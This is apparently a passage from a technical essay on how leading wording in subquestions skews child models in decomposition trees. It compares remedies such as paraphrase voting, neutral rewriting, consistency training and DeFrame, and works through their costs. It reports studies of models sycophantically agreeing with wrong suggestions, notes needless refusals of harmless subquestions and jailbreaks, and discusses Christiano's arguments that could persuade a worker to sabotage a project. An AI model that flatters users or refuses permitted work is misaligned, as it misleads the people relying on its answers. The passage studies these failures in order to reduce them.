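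If the parent receives the subquestions along with their answers, as in the method of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, it should receive the original subquestion with the new answer. Otherwise the leading version could influence the parent directly, and the experiment would no longer measure only the effect that passes through the child's answer.

In trees where later subquestions depend on earlier answers, researchers must rerun the nodes above the reworded subquestion and any sibling subquestion that includes its answer.

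Some effects will look large by chance. In a similar test on conversations, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced one of the model's earlier replies, replayed the user's later messages, and reran the replacements with the largest effects twice more. A tree experiment should do the same before anyone draws conclusions from a particular subquestion.

In a final set of runs, the parent should write every subquestion in a tree to assume the same conclusion, because changing one child at a time cannot reveal the combined effect of a bias in all of them. In the contract tree, each subquestion would assume that Harrow can enforce the clause. If the root answer then changes more often than the single replacements predict, the children's errors are reinforcing each other.

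## What makes a tree less dependent on wording, and at what cost?

Removing the parent's guess from each subquestion before the child reads it probably gives the most benefit for the extra computation. It roughly doubles the number of model calls. Asking each subquestion in five wordings and taking a vote needs about five times as many answers as a plain tree. The vote reduces random changes but not a slant that all five wordings share. Developers can also train a child to give the same answer whatever the wording. This requires no extra computation when the tree runs, but the child may then miss a distinction the parent intended.

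Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested fresh contexts in working trees. The other remedies have been tested mainly on single questions, so how well they would work in a tree is partly guesswork.

### Asking in several wordings

Faghih and colleagues tested self-paraphrasing, a way to use several wordings with little compute. The model writes paraphrases of a question, then answers once with all of them in its context. The table shows results on part of SimpleQA, where models could also decline to answer.

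| Model | Correct, original question | Correct, self-paraphrasing | Wrong, original question | Wrong, self-paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 39.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 21.8% |
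| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 76.3% |

With the paraphrases, six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but five of those six also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. The paraphrases seem mainly to have made these models guess more often, and in a tree, where wrong answers are hard to spot, the extra correct answers don't make up for the extra wrong ones. The method worked best for GPT-4.1, which gave 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no more wrong ones.

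With voting, the child answers each wording separately and the tree uses the most common answer. This makes the child's usual answer more likely, whether or not it is right. Suppose a child answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time under each wording, with independent errors. The majority of five answers is then correct 84% of the time. If the child is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 32% of the time.

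The study's results fit this pattern. On GSM8K, where models are usually right, the most common result was correct more often than the average single wording for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 points. On SimpleQA, where models are usually wrong or decline to answer, the most common result was correct less often for 11 of the 13. This comparison treats all wrong answers as the same result, so a real vote among different names or dates might do better.

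Voting did less well against the original wording, with the most common result beating it in only 8 of 52 comparisons across the 13 models and four datasets. But people wrote most of those original questions with some care, and a parent model's first wording of a subquestion may be easier to improve on.

A slant is harder to remove when every version shares it. Suppose the parent writes "Confirm that this clause lapses after redundancy", and the suggestion makes the child give the wrong answer 60% of the time. A faithful paraphrase, such as "Please verify that redundancy ends this clause", makes the same suggestion. A majority vote over five such versions is then wrong 68% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely. Checking that the paraphrases keep the original meaning doesn't help, because the check could reject a version that leaves out the suggestion.

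### Open questions and both polarities

A yes/no question must name one of its two options, which an open question doesn't have to do. So a parent can't make "Does this clause apply after redundancy?" fully neutral by rewording it. For the same reason, *FramingQA* contains no neutral yes/no questions. Its neutral reference is a multiple-choice question about the same situation.

Open questions can still contain assumptions. "How does this clause apply to an employee who lost her job through redundancy?" slightly suggests that the clause applies, more so than "What effect, if any, does this clause have on her?" Open answers are also harder to combine. If the child's answer is that the clause covers every kind of departure but a court might not enforce it, the parent has to decide whether that counts as a yes, and its own guess may affect the decision.

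When the parent needs a yes or no, it can ask in both polarities and treat a contradiction as a warning.

| "Does this clause apply?" | "Does this clause lapse?" | What the parent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The child consistently says that it applies |
| No | Yes | The child consistently says that it lapses |
| Yes | Yes | The child may be agreeing with whatever the question names |
| No | No | The child may favour "no", or the clause may apply only in part |

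GLM-4-32B's answers would often fall in the last row, because it mostly answered no whichever way the question was asked. The check also catches some random errors. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the two answers contradict each other 18% of the time. When they agree, both are wrong 1.2% of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.82). The parent still needs a way to resolve the other 18%, perhaps an open question or a person's answer to the subquestion.

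Asking both ways does not catch a consistent misreading. If a child interprets "for whatever reason" as covering only resignations, it will answer no and then yes, and the two answers will be consistent. Asking both ways also misses a slant in the background sentence before both questions. If that sentence calls Dana Reid disloyal, the child may favour the company both times, and its answers will still agree.

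### Taking out the parent's guess

A separate model can rewrite each subquestion after the parent writes it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rewriting at the UK AI Security Institute in *Ask Don't Tell*. They took 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions, half of them negative. These included plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that…") and convictions ("I am convinced that…").

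GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each version ten times. Two models then graded the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15, based on signs such as flattery and excessive agreement. Answers to questions scored close to zero, about 24 percentage points lower than answers to assertions.

Two further tests turned the assertions back into questions. In one, the answering model rewrote the assertion itself and then replied. In the other, a separate model rewrote it and passed on the question. The table compares both with a control and with an instruction to reply "without being sycophantic". The coefficients are on a log-odds scale, so the difference between two of them shows how the odds of a high sycophancy score change.

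| Treatment | Coefficient | Odds of scoring above any given level, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.13 | – |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 46% lower |
| Same model rewrites, then answers | 0.16 | 62% lower |
| Separate model rewrites | −0.55 | 81% lower |

For the separate rewriter, for example, the difference is −1.68, and e⁻¹·⁶⁸ ≈ 0.19. The separate rewriter probably worked best because the answering model received only the question, whereas a model that rewrites the question itself still has the assertion in its context. In a tree, this step fits naturally between the parent and the child's fresh context.

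The study measured tone on questions that have no correct answer, so it does not show that rewriting makes answers more accurate. Dubois and colleagues say factual accuracy still needs testing, and they warn that automatic rewriting could subtly distort what the user meant. Most scores were also low to begin with (the median was 1 out of 15).

The results also differ from those of Islam and colleagues, who found that a bare statement of a wrong answer changed more correct answers than a statement of conviction did. In the institute's study, statements of conviction produced the most sycophancy and bare statements the least. The studies may disagree because they measured different things, since "I am convinced" invites a warm or agreeable reply, while a bare statement can mislead a model without affecting its tone. A rewriter that removes only phrases like "I believe" would therefore leave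 in the wording that did the most damage to accuracy in Islam and colleagues' study.

Removing every statement from a subquestion would sometimes remove facts needed to answer it. For example, a subquestion may include "English law governs this contract" because another child has already established it. The same sentence could also be the parent's assumption, and a rewriter given only the subquestion can't distinguish the two cases. Parents could label each statement with its source, such as a document, an earlier answer or their own assumption, so that the rewriter removes only the assumptions.

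Rewriting an assertion as a yes/no question helps, but the question still names one option, as when "I believe the clause applies" becomes "Does the clause apply?" In a tree, the rewriter should produce an open question where it can.

### Limiting what a parent can ask

Paul Christiano makes a related argument about limiting questions in *Universality and security amplification*. He distinguishes occasional failures, which a group can outvote, from messages that reliably make a person behave badly. If an argument persuades someone to sabotage a project, it will also persuade ten copies of that person. For the same reason, voting can't correct a slant that all the voters share.

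Christiano proposes splitting large questions until each worker sees only questions too simple to contain such an argument. He defines the complexity of a question Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that someone picking questions at random would produce Q. Common questions are therefore simple, and people can test them in advance. He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of 100 million questions, which he thinks people could check, but not on a set of 10³⁰. He expects someone to find a better definition of complexity.

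By this definition, splitting makes a question simpler only if many parent questions could have led to the same subquestion. If each parent has N subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as no possible parent question has more than 1/(2N) of the total probability. With three children per node, the limit is one in six. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition. "How does this clause stop a disloyal sales manager from taking clients to a competitor?" probably doesn't, because a reader can guess who is asking and why. Christiano was writing about attacks, but the same condition would also keep out much of the slant a subquestion inherits from the root.

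A contract tree could apply the idea with a short list of permitted question forms, such as "What does [quoted clause] say about [event]?" Researchers could measure once how each form affects a particular child, then reuse the result in every tree. The blanks would also need limits, because someone could fill one with a loaded phrase like "disloyal sales manager" instead of "employee".

These limits rule out some useful questions. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to Wei Dai. People can often translate a sentence without being able to explain how they did it. If no worker is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the tree's best answer may be to recommend a dictionary.

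The contract tree would have a similar problem with whether the restriction is reasonable. Twelve months may be acceptable within 20 miles of the office but not across the whole country, so one worker has to consider the time and the distance together. No worker can do this if each form on the list covers only one term. Christiano also leaves open whether large enough groups of workers who answer only the billion most common questions could become arbitrarily capable.

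### Making the child think first

A child that reasons before answering can check the clause first. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. These changes lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without chain of thought and by 2.38 with it. Chain of thought therefore reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about 15%. The paper gives 17%, apparently because it divides by 2.38 instead of 2.79.

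Reasoning made the model more accurate overall, correcting 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong. But the altered prompts also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5. The test did not include paraphrases. Reasoning may even do harm when the prompt suggests an answer. In the model tested by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy more with chain of thought than with direct answers after worked examples.

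What the child reasons about may matter more. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. They report that this reduced sycophancy to near zero across models, and that the models still responded to real evidence. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. In the contract tree, a child that reads "Surely this clause still applies" would first consider how it would answer "Surely this clause lapses".

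*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses a longer version of the same idea, with four model calls and no training. The model answers a question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. The main tests used eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

One test of DeFrame used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Framing disparity is the difference between a model's bias scores on positively and negatively worded questions. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored −13 on positive questions about disability and 28 on negative ones, a disparity of 41 points. Averaged over the eight models, DeFrame reduced framing disparity by 92% and overall bias by 93%.

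The main weakness of this result is that "Unknown" is the correct answer to every BBQ question tested. A model that always answered "Unknown" would score zero for both bias and framing disparity, even though its answers to subquestions would be useless to a parent node. The method may therefore have worked partly by making models more cautious.

It is also unclear how much the opposite framing contributed. On disability questions, asking Llama 3.1 8B to revise its answer, without a guideline or an opposite framing, reduced the gap from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. On gender, revision alone widened the gap from 3.9 points to 5.1, while the full method narrowed it to 2.5. When the same model wrote free-form answers to stereotype-related prompts, the full method reduced the gap in harmful responses only from 3.1 points to 1.7.

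### Training for consistent answers

Developers can instead train the child to resist slanted wording. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, sometimes agreed with a user's incorrect sum even when they could identify the error. Training on artificial examples stopped them from following such opinions. The training worked best when it left out claims the model could not evaluate on its own.

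Later methods don't need correct answers. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trains a model to respond to a biased prompt as it would to the same prompt without the bias. Training on one of the nine kinds of bias tested also reduced biased reasoning under the other eight. This is encouraging for trees, because nobody can list in advance every way a parent might slant a question.

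The method needs an unbiased version of each prompt, and for some biases no such version exists. For instance, multiple-choice options always appear in some order. In a tree, a rewriter could supply neutral versions of leading subquestions, but a parent's choice of what to ask about has no obvious neutral version.

A child can also be consistent without being accurate. Suppose it answers 70% of neutral subquestions correctly, and training makes it give those same answers under every wording. Its flip rate falls to zero and its strict accuracy is 70%, but it gives the same wrong answers to the other 30% under every wording, so a parent can no longer detect those errors by comparing wordings.

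*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training on a model's outputs with training on its internal activity. Training on outputs gave better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its rules. Training on internal activity barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. That could matter in a tree, because a needlessly refused subquestion leaves its parent without the answer it was meant to supply.

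Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used reinforcement learning with five separate rewards, including ones for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context and being factually correct. Across five models, the training reduced the tendency to follow a suggested answer on a separate test by 17 points at best, although it had not included suggestions of that kind.

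### What the remedies cost

A tree with three children per node and three levels below the root has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 nodes, 39 of which answer subquestions. Asking every subquestion in five wordings and merging the answers before splitting further takes 1 + 5 × 39 = 196 answers. If each wording has its own subtree instead, every node has 15 children rather than three, and the tree takes 1 + 15 + 225 + 3,375 = 3,616 answers.

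The next table gives the number of model calls under each remedy. It leaves out any extra calls for writing paraphrases or merging answers.

| Remedy | Calls |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Open questions, fixed forms or a trained child | 40 |
| Child reasons first | 40, with longer answers |
| Separate model rewrites each subquestion | 79 |
| Both polarities, merged | 79 |
| DeFrame on each subquestion | 157 |
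| Five wordings, merged | 196 |
| Both polarities, each with its own subtree | 259 |
| Five wordings, each with its own subtree | 3,616 |

The gap grows quickly with depth. With a fourth level, merging five wordings takes 601 answers, while keeping five separate subtrees takes 54,241. But with early merging, how each subquestion is split further depends on only one version of it, so a slant in that version can still affect which questions come next.

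A developer could instead use the same 196 answers to ask only the top-level subquestions in five wordings, letting each wording grow its own subtree and using one wording below that. This would show whether the top-level wording changes how the tree splits the question, but it handles random errors much worse. Suppose only the bottom-level answers can be wrong, each is wrong 10% of the time, and a top-level answer needs all nine of the bottom-level answers below it to be right. Voting on every subquestion gives a wrong top-level answer 7% of the time. Voting only at the top level gives a wrong answer 70% of the time, because each subtree is wrong 61% of the time before the vote.

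Each subquestion can be asked in two wordings first, and in three more only if the answers disagree. With independent 10% error rates, this needs about 100 answers for the whole tree, compared with 196 when all five wordings are always used, but each merged answer is wrong 1.5% of the time instead of 0.9%. Two wordings with the same slant also tend to agree, in which case the other three are never used. The rewriter should therefore remove the guess from the subquestion before it is paraphrased. Using the rewriter together with this two-then-three method would take about 139 calls, still fewer than DeFrame.

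### When wording should matter

A child that ignores wording may also ignore a difference in meaning that matters to the parent's task. The answer to "Does this clause apply to Dana Reid?" is yes, but the answer to "Would a court apply this clause to Dana Reid?" depends on the rest of the tree, even though the two questions look like paraphrases. The parent may also write "Assume for now that the clause is valid" to work out what would follow. A rewriter might mistake that sentence for a guess and delete it, and a child trained to resist suggestions might not answer under that assumption.

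*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy should also preserve a model's ability to change its mind in response to evidence. If one child finds a letter in which Harrow releases Reid from the clause, and the parent tells a second child about it, the second child should change its answer, even though the message looks much like pressure. Mohsin and colleagues address this by defining resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence separately. Bhalla and Gligorić also check for responsiveness to evidence.

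To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a child makes mistakes on 10% of subquestions, whether or not they depend on a fine distinction. After training, it makes mistakes on 30% of those that do and 2% of the rest. If s is the share of subquestions that depend on a fine distinction, the child's new overall error rate is 0.02 + 0.28s, which is higher than 10% when s is above about 29%.

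That share may be higher in a tree than in a set of unrelated questions, because a parent often splits a question into parts that differ by only a few words. In the contract tree, one subquestion is whether twelve months is longer than necessary, and another is whether 20 miles is wider than necessary. A child that treats these as two wordings of the same question will give the same answer to both.
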